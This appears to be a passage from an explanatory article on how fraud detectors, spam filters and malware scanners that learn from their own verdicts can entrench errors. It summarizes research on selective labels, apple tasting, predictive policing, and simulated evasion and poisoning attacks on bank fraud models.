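The bank could avoid this by keeping blocked cases in the data, labeled as fraud. But then it would keep blocking the group after the thieves had left, because every blocked customer would count as another fraud. This practice caused the rise in false alarms that Pombal and colleagues measured.

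### Where the model is too simple

Real detectors can change how they group cases. A decision tree, for instance, splits a group further when a feature separates the harmful labels from the benign ones. Suppose all 100 attacks use a newly registered phone, but only 20 of the 100 benign cases do. Among those 120 cases, p is 0.83, so the critical c falls from 0.40 to 0.24, and a c of 0.3 is now enough. A useful new feature can therefore break the loop without any extra fraud reports. Thieves can raise the critical c by copying customers more closely. If that lowers p to 0.25, c has to reach 0.8.

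The model also leaves out random variation. With 100 attacks and a c of 0.3, the bank should expect 30 reports a month, but in about 2% of months it will get 40 or more, enough to flag the group. The chance of at least one such month in a year is about 22%. With 10 attacks among 10 benign cases, the chance of being flagged in any one month is 35%, and with 1,000 among 1,000 it is practically zero. These figures assume that victims report independently. Large, steady streams of attacks are therefore the most likely to stay hidden below the critical value, provided the bank reviews what it flags.

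Assuming perfect review is also generous, because attacks that fool a detector may well fool a busy investigator too. If investigators recognize only a share r of the attacks they review and clear the rest, attacks make up a share r × p of a flagged group's labels. The group stays flagged only if r is at least t/p, the same minimum that applies to c. In the example, investigators who recognize 35% of the attacks would produce a share of 0.175, and the detector would stop flagging the group.

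Finally, the model assumes that labels in one group have no effect on another. In practice a detector generalizes, so frauds reported in one group can raise the scores of a similar group where nobody reports anything. But generalizing can also do harm. In the opening example, the bank let a €1,500 theft through because of false labels on €900 thefts.

### What it costs to keep looking

A detector that checks only what it flags can still find attacks it has been missing if it sometimes flags cases it believes to be harmless. The theory of apple tasting is about how many mistakes this takes. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced it in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* and later treated it more fully in *Apple tasting* (2000). The learner handles one case in each of T rounds and sees the label only if it "accepts" the case, which here means flagging a payment so that investigators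 check it.

Suppose only one of a very large number of payment patterns is fraudulent. A learner that sees every label passes that pattern only once, because it then sees the label. But if the learner sees labels only for the payments it flags, and flags nothing without evidence, it could pass the same fraud 10,000 times in 10,000 rounds.

*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) describes a simple remedy for such cases, which is to flag a pattern once the learner has passed it √T times, where T is the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the fraudulent pattern gets through at most 100 times before a check exposes it. Each false alarm also comes only after 100 passes, so there are fewer than 100 false alarms. The learner therefore makes fewer than 200 mistakes, compared with one for a learner that sees every outcome and 10,000 for one that never checks.

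Helmbold and colleagues proved a general version, which Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate. Take any deterministic method that makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses when it sees all the labels. It can be converted into a method for one-sided feedback whose expected number of mistakes is at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The conversion randomly flags some cases that the original method would have passed, and does so less often over time. For the single fraudulent pattern, M₊ is 0 and M₋ is 1, so the bound is 200 errors in 10,000 rounds (2%) and 2,000 errors in a million rounds (0.2%).

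Raman and colleagues also prove that, when some rule available to the learner fits all the true labels, the lowest achievable number of mistakes stays constant, grows with √T or grows with T. Growth with √T never occurs when the learner sees every label, so it results from one-sided feedback. But one-sided feedback doesn't always cause it. If every pattern but one were fraudulent, a learner could flag everything and would make only one mistake, because flagging the exception would reveal its true label.

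An investigator with a backlog can choose which payments to check first, but this doesn't help when nothing distinguishes the bad pattern in advance. Devale and colleagues analyze a learner that picks the order of its cases, and for the single hidden pattern, their theorem still gives a number of mistakes that grows roughly with √T.

Random checks have an advantage over a fixed schedule, although both work. Chase and Mehalel prove that a learner without randomness can succeed whenever a randomized one can. But the difference in their number of mistakes widens if no rule fits the labels perfectly. If the best rule makes about √T mistakes in T rounds, the randomized learner's mistakes grow roughly with √T and the non-randomized learner's with T^(3/4). For 10,000 rounds, that is about 100 mistakes against 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

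These guarantees hold even if an adversary picks the cases, which makes them attractive for fraud detection. But they assume that the learner knows which labels are missing, so they don't cover a detector trained on cases labeled benign by default. The results that compare the learner with one fixed rule also don't guarantee that it will keep up if the definition of a harmful case keeps changing.

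### Why greedy learners get stuck

A greedy learner acts on its current best estimate and updates on whatever labels result, with no extra checks. A detector that learns only from the cases it flags is greedy unless someone adds extra checks. Jiang and colleagues prove that a greedy learner can stay wrong forever, but their proof depends on a group that shares no features with the other cases. This group makes up a tenth of all cases, and its true value lies just above the cut-off.

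After 100 labeled examples from the group, the typical error of the estimate in the proof's set-up is 1/√100, or 0.1. If the true value is 0.1 above the cut-off, the estimate has a 16% chance of falling below the cut-off, and the chance is greater if the true value is closer. If that happens, the learner rejects the group permanently, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In a real detector, labels from other groups might move the estimate back above the cut-off, so the proof shows only that greedy learning can fail, not that it usually does.

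Jiang and colleagues also tested greedy learning on ten public datasets, including records of bank marketing, credit and income. They trained a first model on 5% of each dataset and used it to accept or reject the rest, getting labels only for the cases it accepted. Their alternative gives a bonus to cases the model is uncertain about, so the model accepts more of them.

With linear regression and a cut-off at the midpoint of the data, the bonus cut the total loss on the bank marketing data from 164 to 75. With logistic regression updated in batches, the loss was 23.2 with or without the bonus. On the German credit data, however, the bonus cut logistic regression's loss from 35.7 to 20.3. Sculley had earlier found that a greedy spam filter did better than one using the apple-tasting conversion. How much a detector gains from extra checks therefore depends heavily on the data, and the worst-case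 theory can't predict it.

The best policy can be to stop collecting labels, even though this may let an error persist. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studies a lender facing a single group of applicants with an unknown repayment rate. If the lender values early profits more than later ones, the best policy includes a point at which it stops lending to the group. The lender then gets no new repayment data, so it never resumes lending, even if the group was a good risk. If the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, the best policy always keeps some chance of lending. Similarly, a fraud team with quarterly targets may stop checking a group because the checks cost more than they seem likely to save, and fraud in that group can then continue undetected.

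### Retraining when the model changes its own data

Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about. For example, a new fraud model changes which frauds thieves attempt, and next month's data reflect that. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that result from its use produces the same model.

A 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model:

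εβ/γ < 1

Here ε is how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit, β is how strongly the slope of the training loss responds to a change in the data, and γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the ratio is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance between any two models, so repeated retraining leads to the same model from every starting point. By contrast, the group at c = 0.3 stays wherever it began.

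The theorem assumes that engineers see every label. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining can go when only accepted cases have labels, even if the population never reacts to the model. Its example can be pictured as lending to applicants who would all repay. Ten percent are type A and 90% are type B. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum. It gives type A a score of θ and type B a score of −θ, and the lender accepts anyone with a score of at least 0.

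With labels for every applicant, retraining sets θ to 0, the least damaging value for a model this crude. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender rejects everyone of type B and sees only type A repay. Retraining on type A alone pushes θ to its maximum. The model then gives type B, who make up 90% of applicants, the highest default probability it can, though all of them would repay.

The same thing happens to a fraud detector that learns only from the payments it flags. If all the payments were fraudulent, it would come to classify the 90% it never checked as harmless with certainty. This detector gets stuck because one number has to serve both groups, whereas the learner in Jiang and colleagues' proof gets stuck because one group shares nothing with the others. So, depending on how it extrapolates, a detector may become more confident about a group that has dropped out of its data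 rather than forgetting it.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving each unlabeled case a range for its chance of a positive label and training against the worst value in that range. They narrow the range by assuming that similar cases have similar chances. They tested this in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. By the end, the average range for rejected applicants had narrowed to between 0.16 and 0.24, and their model was closer than four alternatives to a model trained with every label. One of those alternatives, reusing data from earlier rounds, did hardly any better than training on accepted applicants alone.

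A lender can't tell from accepted applicants alone how similar the rejected ones are, so in one test the researchers estimated this from a small set of applicants accepted at random. The method also assumes that the labels of accepted cases are correct, which is a problem for fraud detection. If a bank labels every undisputed payment as legitimate, the method won't correct for the missed frauds among them.

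### When police records follow patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar loop in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Its simplest model has one officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, with a probability equal to its share of recorded crime, and records any crime found there. Nobody records crime in the other area that day.

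Suppose patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to the first area and 11% of visits to the second. The second area should get about 52% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on chance and on the initial records. If each area starts with one recorded crime, every split is equally likely.

Reports from residents don't depend on where the officer goes, so they have the same effect as c does for a bank. Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports can reduce the runaway effect but not remove it. Their formula suggests the reduction can be very large. If reports and officers' findings have equal weight in the records, the second area ends up with 54% of the patrols, very close to the right share. If reports have a weight of only 5%, it ends up with 71%.

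A fraud detector can do better than this because it only has to put each group on the correct side of a threshold. Once c exceeds t/p, the detector flags the group and the error disappears. The police model has to get a proportion right, so even a small bias in the records skews the patrols.

The two loops also differ in how people respond. In the police model, crime rates stay the same wherever the officer goes, whereas in payment fraud, thieves move to the kinds of payment that banks don't check. Both loops depend on honest and even reporting. Ensign and colleagues assume that residents' reports follow the true crime rates, though they cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

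Their remedy is to discard a share of the crimes the officer finds in each area, equal to the share of days the officer visits it. The police would discard 90% of the crimes found in an area visited on 90% of days, but only 10% in an area visited on 10% of days. In simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California, this brought the patrols close to the correct split of 57% to 43% between two areas, whereas the unadjusted model sent every patrol to one of them.

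The adjustment works because the officer always has some chance of visiting either area. With a fixed threshold, payments that score below it have no chance of a score-based check. A bank that relies on those checks alone has no findings from these payments to adjust.

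## What experiments on bank fraud models show

According to the group model, a detector keeps missing a kind of fraud if outsiders report too little of it. In the closest test on real bank data, by Paladini and colleagues, simulated thieves stole large sums from detectors that learned from their own misses. But every detector in the study learned from false labels, so we can't tell how much those labels increased the losses.

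### Thieves against six detectors

The experiments used about 471,000 transfers that about 58,500 customers of an Italian bank made between October 2014 and February 2015. Experts had checked these transfers by hand and found them legitimate. Paladini and colleagues added about 4,800 frauds, or 1% of the total. A few hundred of these were real, and the rest were synthetic, imitating either thieves who log in with stolen passwords or malware that redirects a customer's own transfer.

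Five of the six detectors were standard models: logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM), a random forest, a small neural network, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The sixth, an "active-learning" detector, paired the random forest with a network that detects unusual transfers. In a test, the detectors caught 90% to 94% of the ordinary frauds but also flagged 4% to 9% of legitimate transfers. The researchers retrained them every one or two weeks and gave recent transfers more weight, so a transfer from four months earlier counted about half as much as a new one.

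In each simulation, a thief attacks 30 customers over eight weeks. The thief chooses the number, size and timing of the transfers, but the bank's system computes the features that depend on the customer's history and assigns the labels. If the detector flags a transfer, the bank freezes the account and the thief loses that victim. Otherwise the transfer enters the training data as legitimate.

Victims never report fraud in this simulation. Investigators check only flagged transfers, so the outside discovery rate, c, is zero, and missed frauds enter the training data at the next update. A 90-day training cut-off would have kept all of them out for the whole eight weeks. The lack of reports is hard to believe for the largest thefts. In the worst case, the average victim lost about €34,000, and many people would have called the bank long before losing that much.

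### What the thieves stole

A thief with no knowledge of the detector has only some of the victims' past transfers and trains a stand-in model on the same bank's data from 2012–13. A thief with partial knowledge also knows which features the detector uses and when the bank retrains it. A thief with full knowledge has an exact copy of the detector.

| Thief's knowledge | Money stolen | Submitted frauds that passed | Victims for whom the bank caught a fraud |
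|---|---|---|---|
| None | €42,000–€350,000 | 49–83% | 54–91% |
| Partial | €51,000–€388,000 | 52–82% | 53–90% |
| Full | €213,000–€1,029,000 | 100% | 0% |

Each range covers six detectors and three strategies, from cautious to greedy, with retraining every two weeks. Each result is the average of three runs.

The same detectors had missed only 6% to 10% of ordinary frauds, so testing transfers on a stand-in first clearly works. It also takes some effort, because the stand-in rejected about nine out of ten planned thefts in the no-knowledge case. The pass rates in the table count only the thefts it accepted. Knowing the detector's features and schedule didn't consistently help the thief. The choice of detector mattered more. A greedy thief with no knowledge took €350,000 from the SVM but only €65,000 from the random forest.

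The total stolen also rose in the no-knowledge tests, by an average of 21% to 128% a week, depending on the detector and the strategy. Paladini and colleagues attribute this growth to poisoning by the missed frauds.

### Three explanations for the growth

The researchers didn't include a run in which the detector stayed the same for eight weeks, so they couldn't check that explanation. At least two other things could have made the thefts grow.

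One explanation for the rise in losses is that the thief planned it. The cautious strategy's settings include a 75% increase in the amount and a 40% increase in the number of transfers, and the greedy strategy's include a 175% increase in the amount, all within limits. Losses would therefore rise even if the detector never changed and kept missing these transfers. Carminati, Santini and colleagues had already described in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020) how a thief can use a stand-in model to evade a bank's model without poisoning its training data.

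The other is the customer's profile, the payment history that each missed fraud becomes part of. Two of the detectors use the difference between a transfer and the customer's average over the past 30 days. Suppose a customer has made four transfers of €200 in that time. A theft of €900 is €700 above the average. If the detector misses it, the average rises to €340, so a theft of €1,040 is now also €700 above the average. The thief can take €140 more without looking more suspicious by this measure, even though nobody has retrained the detector.

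Four of the detectors also check whether the recipient's account is new to the customer. If the thief sends money to the same account twice, the account is new only the first time. In *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, a thesis from the same university in Milan, Ventura writes that such thefts "mislead detectors into believing in a behavior change from the customer". Ventura counts this effect as part of the poisoning, but it happens as soon as the bank updates the customer's profile, whereas a false label has no effect until the bank retrains the detector.

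A rough count suggests that the profiles may have mattered more than the labels. The published rates imply that between 55 and 113 frauds got through per run in the no-knowledge tests, which is few compared with the roughly 4,800 other frauds in the data. The resulting false labels were also spread over 30 customers with different habits, so probably few fell into any one group of similar transfers. Training on a fraud labeled "legitimate" also changes a model little if the fraud already scores close to 0, because the label nearly matches the score.

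For an individual victim, however, the same numbers are large, because the average customer made about eight transfers in four months and the thief added two to four. This doesn't prove that the profiles caused the growth, since even a few dozen false labels can affect the detector if they lie close to its threshold. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to run the same attack on the same victims in four ways.

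| Run | Retraining | Missed frauds in the training data | Missed frauds in the customer's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion only | No | None | Left out |
| Altered profile | No | None | Included |
| Correct labels | Yes | Labeled as fraud | Included |
| False labels | Yes | Labeled as legitimate | Included |

The effect of the labels would be the extra money stolen in the "false labels" run compared with the "correct labels" run. The difference in money stolen between the "altered profile" and "evasion only" runs would be the effect of the profile. Paladini and colleagues ran only the last of the four.

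The two kinds of damage need different repairs. The averages and totals in these detectors cover at most 30 days, so a missed fraud drops out of them within a month, although the detector may treat the recipient's account as familiar for longer. A false label stays in the training data until somebody corrects or deletes it. When a customer reports an old fraud, the bank should therefore correct the label, remove the fraud from the customer's profile, and recompute the features of the customer's later transfers in the training data, since those were calculated from a history that included the fraud.

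### Weekly or two-weekly retraining

Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between retraining every week and every two weeks, although weekly retraining might be expected to help the thief if false labels drove the losses, because the labels would take effect sooner. The one exception was the neural network against a thief with full knowledge, who stole €729,000 to €914,000 with weekly retraining and €461,000 to €555,000 with retraining every two weeks.

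This is only weak evidence against the false-label explanation, because both schedules put the same kind of false labels into training and the results are noisy. When the researchers added filters that remove unusual training examples, the change in the average amount stolen by thieves with limited knowledge ranged from a 32% fall to a 46% rise. They attributed such swings to which customers the thief happened to pick. With that much noise, a moderate effect of the schedule could easily go unnoticed in three runs.

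Ventura did find a large difference in tests with 15 victims and eight detectors. The table compares the money stolen when detectors were retrained every week and every two weeks. It covers victims who sent money within Italy and a cautious thief who raised both the amounts and the number of transfers.

| Thief's knowledge | Thief's schedule | Weekly total divided by two-weekly total |
|---|---|---|
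| Full | Same as the bank's | 3.8 to 5.7 |
| Partial | Same as the bank's | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| None | Weekly in both cases | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Ventura's explanation is that weekly retraining speeds up the poisoning. But a thief who follows the bank's schedule also gets twice as many rounds with weekly retraining as with two-weekly retraining, and raises the amounts in each one. If a thief steals €100 in the first round and 50% more in each later round, eight weekly rounds bring in about €4,900 and four two-weekly rounds about €800. This sixfold difference would appear even if the detector learned nothing.

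The bottom row of the table supports this reading. Thieves who didn't know the bank's retraining schedule worked weekly whatever it was, and the bank's choice of schedule then made little difference. The comparison is imperfect because the bank never caught the thieves with full knowledge, so their increases could build up for the full eight weeks. Still, none of these results is a good reason for a bank to retrain less often.

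Biarese's *AdvBench*, another Milan thesis, compared types of attack against five detectors, all retrained every two weeks. Some attacks alter a transfer repeatedly, using only the stand-in's verdict as a guide. Others calculate which change would lower the stand-in's score fastest, which works only if the stand-in is a model such as a neural network. When the attacker knew nothing about the detector, the most profitable attack was always one that used only the verdict. Attacks that calculated their changes generally stole much less, but the bank also caught them less often.

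Biarese also tested an attack that one of Paladini's co-authors had designed, similar to the one in the 2023 study. An attacker with no knowledge of the detector stole €3.0 million to €3.8 million when the detector was a random forest, more than fifty times what the thieves stole against the random forest in Paladini's study. One likely reason is that Biarese's random forest was far less strict. It flagged about 0.1% of legitimate transfers and caught 68% of ordinary frauds, whereas Paladini's flagged 7% and caught 94%. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but both fed missed frauds back into training as legitimate, so the feedback loop alone can't explain the gap.

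Biarese points out that the same software could measure evasion alone if the simulation stopped at the first update. The thesis reports only runs that continue past that point, on the grounds that they already include the evasion. A run that stopped early would show how much a thief can steal in two weeks, but not how much a thief could steal in eight weeks from a detector that stayed the same.

### Training on artificial frauds

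Paladini and colleagues propose a defense that aims to catch the first theft before it can produce a false label. The defense adds four steps to each retraining.

1. Engineers train the detector as usual.
2. They take random genuine transfers, keep the amount and time, and change details such as the recipient's account and the internet address. The result looks like the work of a thief who copies the customer's habits but has to send the money somewhere else.
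3. They run these artificial frauds through the detector and keep the ones it misses.
4. They put those into the training data in place of the original transfers, with the label "fraud", and train the detector again.

The artificial cases made up 10% to 50% of the fraud examples, depending on the detector. In the group model, each one raises the share of harmful labels in its group, as a customer's report would. Because the artificial frauds closely resemble genuine transfers, they can also lead the detector to flag more genuine transfers as fraud.

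Against thieves with limited knowledge, the defense cut losses by 45% to 100% for five of the six detectors. XGBoost did best, with the thief getting nothing in four of its six tests and no more than €3,270 in the other two. The sixth, the active-learning detector, gained least, with results ranging from a 71% fall in losses to a 32% rise in one test. The study's introduction reports that the defense cut average losses by 32% to 96% against these thieves, which doesn't match the detailed results, where the 32% is a rise. Against thieves with full knowledge, losses fell by 18% to 84% across all six detectors.

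As a tradeoff, false alarms increased by 13% to 83%. A detector that used to flag 5,000 out of every 100,000 legitimate transfers would flag between about 5,700 and 9,100. Whether that is worth it depends on how many careful thieves a bank faces, which we can't learn from a simulation.

The defense was better at stopping first thefts than later ones. When a greedy thief with partial knowledge attacked the SVM, the total stolen fell by 68%, but the average weekly growth in thefts rose from 83% to 256%. Only about 14 frauds per run got through in that test, so one or two large ones could have produced the jump. Paladini and colleagues suggest that the first successful theft has already poisoned the detector by the time later ones occur, but the altered customer profile would explain the pattern just as well.

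The researchers also assume that the training data are clean before the attack begins, which they could do because experts had inspected the bank's transfers. A bank whose detector has learned from its own misses for years can't make that assumption, and artificial frauds don't correct the false labels already in its data.

Two better-known defenses, the filter for unusual training examples and standard adversarial training, did not consistently help. The filter misses thefts that resemble normal payments. Adversarial training, which the researchers tested on the neural network, trains a model on examples with small calculated changes, but a thief's transfers probably differ from genuine ones in other ways.

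### When false alarms become fraud labels

In the experiment by Pombal and colleagues, all the wrong labels come from false alarms rather than missed attacks. This is because the bank labels blocked account applications as fraud and eventually learns which of the others were fraudulent.

False alarms can make up most of a bank's fraud labels. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches half the frauds while flagging 5% of the legitimate applicants. The bank stores 500 real frauds and 4,950 false alarms as fraud, and later adds the 500 frauds it missed. Of the resulting 5,950 fraud labels, 83% are wrong. If the bank had mislabeled only the 500 missed frauds, recording them as benign, they would make up only about 0.5% of its benign labels.

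When fraud is rare, false alarms can make up most of the fraud labels, while missed frauds barely change the benign labels overall and do their damage where they cluster. This may be why the harm is clear in the experiment by Pombal and colleagues, who could also compare the bank's labels with the true ones, but hard to isolate in the one by Paladini's group.

False alarms lead to more false alarms because of how engineers set the threshold. They choose it so that the new version flags 5% of the applicants whom the bank has labeled legitimate. People whom an earlier version blocked by mistake are now labeled as frauds, so flagging others like them doesn't count toward the 5%. The threshold can therefore drop until the detector flags a further 5% of the applicants still labeled legitimate. This is how the true false-alarm rate for older applicants could reach 30% while the bank still measured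 5%.

Two adjustments failed to solve the problem. The researchers first set separate thresholds for younger and older applicants so that each group had the same false alarm rate according to the bank's labels, but the true rates still tended to drift apart as wrong labels accumulated. They then dropped the oldest training data, which many companies do to save storage. This seemed to bring the measured rate closer to the true one, but it widened the gap between the age groups.

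## Spam filters and malware scanners that learn from their own verdicts

Some mail servers train their spam filters on the filters' own verdicts, whereas a bank usually labels a payment as legitimate because nobody has complained about it. If the filter gives a message a very low or very high score, the server stores the message as a training example without asking anyone. Developers call this automatic learning, and it helps new servers, which have few user reports to train on. But if a spam message scores low enough, the server stores it as an example of good mail.

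### Which messages count as good mail

SpamAssassin, Rspamd and Stalwart are open-source filters that combine fixed rules with a statistical classifier. The rules add or subtract points, for instance when the sender is on a blocklist. The classifier also adds or subtracts points, based mostly on the words in the message. Only the classifier learns from stored messages.

| | SpamAssassin | Rspamd | Stalwart |
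|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learned as good mail | Score below 0.1 | Score of −0.5 or less in the sample settings | Flagged as spam, but the sender is in the recipient's address book or is replying to the recipient |
| Learned as spam | Score of 12 or more | Score of 6 or more in the sample settings | Flagged as spam, and sent to a spam trap or listed on at least two blocklists |

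(A spam trap is an address that exists only to attract spam.)

The filters differ most in how far the classifier can influence its own training labels. SpamAssassin leaves the classifier's points out of the score it uses for automatic learning. Its developers don't support training on the classifier's own verdicts because experiments strongly indicated that this works badly, according to the manual for *sa-learn*, the program that trains the classifier. The classifier can only veto a label. In the code of *AutoLearnThreshold.pm*, a message doesn't count as good mail if the classifier has given it more than one point towards spam.

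Rspamd decides whether to learn from a message after all the rules have run, including the classifier, so the classifier's own points seem to count toward that decision. The code in Rspamd's *lua_bayes_learn.lua* limits this feedback by skipping any message that the classifier already puts, with at least 95% probability, in the category Rspamd is about to teach it. It also skips mail from the local network and from users who have logged in.

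Rspamd also has a balance check that can pause the learning of good mail when the filter has about 1.1 times as many good examples as spam examples. Good mail piles up quickly. In *rspamd*, a post to the filter's mailing list, Wass (2021) counted 4,170 examples of good mail and 199 of spam after a week. If only 2% of the "good" messages were missed spam, the filter would have 83 false labels against 199 spam examples. Another operator reported ten times as much good mail as spam with the balance check switched on, in a question that Galster (2024) answered in *autolearn spam only works partially*. The documentation lists the check as on by default, but it is off in the code for version 3.14.3, and the documented switch appears not to turn it on, so it is safer for operators to check the counts themselves.

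Stalwart has the strictest rule. According to Stalwart's *Automatic learning*, the server adds a training example only when it has a reason independent of the classifier to be certain of the label, so a low score alone never makes a message an example of good mail. The rules for learning spam are less useful against missed attacks because they apply only to messages that the filter has classified as spam. They add a message that the classifier missed only if the spam trap or the blocklists cause the filter to classify it as spam.

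### One missed message

Suppose a spammer takes over a small company's email account and sends fake invoices. The company has a good reputation, the text is short and polite, and none of SpamAssassin's rules match. The server then makes three checks.

1. The score without the classifier is 0. This is below 0.1, so the message may count as good mail.
2. The classifier has no opinion and adds no points, so it doesn't veto the label.
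3. The total is 0, well below the usual spam threshold of 5.

The server delivers the invoice and adds its words to the classifier's counts for good mail. This is a default benign label, because the only evidence for it is that no rule matched. Rspamd's sample settings require slightly more evidence, a score of −0.5, which means something counted in the message's favor.

After a few hundred such invoices, the spammer sends the same text from a server on several blocklists. The rules give it 5.5 points, enough to stop it, but the classifier now subtracts 1.5, and the message reaches the inbox with a score of 4. (These point values are invented.) SpamAssassin doesn't learn from this message, because its score without the classifier is still 5.5. The classifier's mistake therefore can't directly produce another false label, but it can do so indirectly, because a classifier that has learned to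 treat the wording as legitimate will no longer veto learning from similar messages that match no rules.

SpamAssassin also learns nothing from messages that score between 0.1 and 12, whereas a bank stores nearly every undisputed payment as legitimate. Skipping these messages keeps out many false labels, but the ones that remain come from spam that the rules missed completely. If a user later submits one of the invoices as spam, SpamAssassin removes the old label and learns the correct one.

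Stalwart wouldn't have learned from the first invoice. But if the company is in the recipient's address book, the address-book rule delivers the invoice even when the filter correctly classifies it as spam. Stalwart then stores it as good mail, because the independent evidence, which is wrong here, overrides the classifier's correct verdict.

### When a filter copies another filter's mistakes

In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh trained new filters only on other filters' verdicts, errors included, and measured the effect. The verdicts covered 123,100 messages sorted by a commercial desktop filter, and 266,424 messages to one user, sorted by both a webmail service and SpamAssassin's rules.

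The table shows the share of spam that each filter missed. In each row, the researchers set the new filters to make the same number of false alarms as the original. Naive Bayes and logistic regression are common kinds of classifier.

| Source of the labels | Original filter | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with user labels instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop filter | 6.64% | 0.29% | 5.98% | 0.04% |
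| Webmail service | 0.81% | 0.14% | 1.03% | 0.04% |
| SpamAssassin's rules | 16.70% | 18.86% | 31.36% | 0.65% |

The desktop filter compares each message with spam that people have already reported. Its misses depend on whether somebody reported a similar message first, which has little to do with the wording. For a new filter that uses only the message itself, these errors are effectively random and largely cancel out. SpamAssassin relies more on patterns in the text, so a new filter can learn which kinds of spam SpamAssassin misses. Logistic regression concentrates on whatever separates messages labeled spam from the rest, and Cormack and Mojdeh suggest that this makes it better at reproducing the original filter's errors.

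These results fit the earlier distinction between random and selective errors. They also show that learning from a filter's verdicts can help. Even when the naive Bayes filter was trained on SpamAssassin's labels, adding its score to SpamAssassin's reduced missed spam from 16.70% to 9.13%. Cormack and Mojdeh report that SpamAssassin's automatic learning gave a small improvement in earlier tests, including one on 49,086 messages in Cormack and Lynam's *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*.

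However, the experiment covers only one generation. The original filters stayed the same, but in a feedback loop the new filter would supply the next set of labels. Users labeled only about 1% of each set in the last column, at most 1,000 of the desktop filter's messages and 3,843 of the others. Asking them about these few uncertain messages still worked much better than copying any of the three filters.

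### Labels from users

User reports can correct missed spam, but they may not reveal good mail sent to the spam folder. In Sculley's 2007 set-up, users never open that folder, so the only mistakes they reveal are spam messages in the inbox. This can make a perceptron, a simple classifier that changes only after a mistake, perform very badly, because every correction makes it stricter. Sculley got better results from classifiers that also learn from messages they got right by a narrow margin, which gives them examples of good mail too.

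In that set-up, users correct missed spam as long as they label what they see. Most people don't label most of their mail. Many systems treat an unreported message as good, but Stalwart doesn't. According to Stalwart's *Training*, moving a message to the junk folder creates a spam example, but deleting it creates neither a spam example nor a good one.

Some user reports are also wrong. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, found that inaccurate labels could harm or even break filters that performed almost perfectly with accurate ones. Their changes made filters resistant to random errors but helped less with the errors of real people.

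A year later Cormack came to doubt that last finding. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) used 80,476 emails from the energy company Enron, each labeled as spam or good mail by at least two visitors to a website. Two labels for the same email disagreed 10% of the time, which implies that a single label was wrong about 5.2% of the time.

Cormack and Kołcz trained 17 filters on one set of visitors' labels. The best filter had an error rate of 6.76% when measured against the second set, and 0.85% when measured against more accurate labels that the researchers made by combining the filters' outputs. It made about one-sixth as many errors as the people who trained it, but testing it against their labels would have made it look less accurate than they were. Cormack and Kołcz argue that errors in the test labels distorted the 2008 results in the same way,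 and that filters cope with human errors about as well as with random ones.

That is reassuring about careless mistakes but less so about missed attacks. All the filters read only the text of the messages, and the researchers acknowledge that the combined labels might reflect "group think". A spam message that fooled every filter would count as good mail in the test, so the 0.85% could leave out the worst misses. The visitors also judged each message they labeled, whereas a benign label assigned by default involves no judgment. Compared with the reference labels for these emails, the visitors called 10.5% of the good messages spam but only 4.2% of the spam good. Cormack and Kołcz expect labels from a "report spam" button, where any unreported message counts as good, to be even less accurate.

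Users may also mislabel mail deliberately. A spammer can open mailboxes on a service, send spam to them and mark it as "not spam". On a Stalwart server, one user's labels affect the filtering of everyone's mail, though they affect that user's own mail more. Unlike the thief in the bank experiments, this attacker controls some of the labels directly, so more user feedback doesn't necessarily mean better training data. *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposes relying on reporters with a good record. A service can also choose which messages to ask users about, as in the patent *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, so that spammers can't simply label their own mail.

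### Malware scanners that label their own training data

New apps appear faster than analysts can examine them, so researchers have built malware scanners that train on their own verdicts, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true labels. *DroidEvolver* (2019) describes such a scanner for Android apps. The scanner combines the scores of five simple classifiers and uses the result to update them, with no human labels after the initial training.

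The original test used 33,294 harmless apps and 34,722 malicious ones, so about half were malware. *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2021) tested the method again after correcting such unrealistic proportions. Its performance suddenly collapsed, according to the summary in *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025). The scanner made errors, trained on them and made more, which researchers call self-poisoning. Kan and colleagues designed an improved version, but it also deteriorated quickly when it trained only on its own labels.

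One likely reason the proportions matter is that false alarms make up a larger share of the cases labeled harmful when harmful cases are rare, as with the bank's account applications. If a scanner catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps, about 5% of its malware labels are wrong when half the apps are malicious, but a third are wrong when only a tenth of the apps are malicious.

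*MORPH* (2024) compares a detector that updates itself with the same detector left alone, which the bank experiments did not do. The detector was the improved version of DroidEvolver. Even without updates, its performance fell over time because malware changed. Updating it on its own labels was meant to improve it, but instead lowered its F1 score by a further 2.65%, a modest loss. (F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct.)

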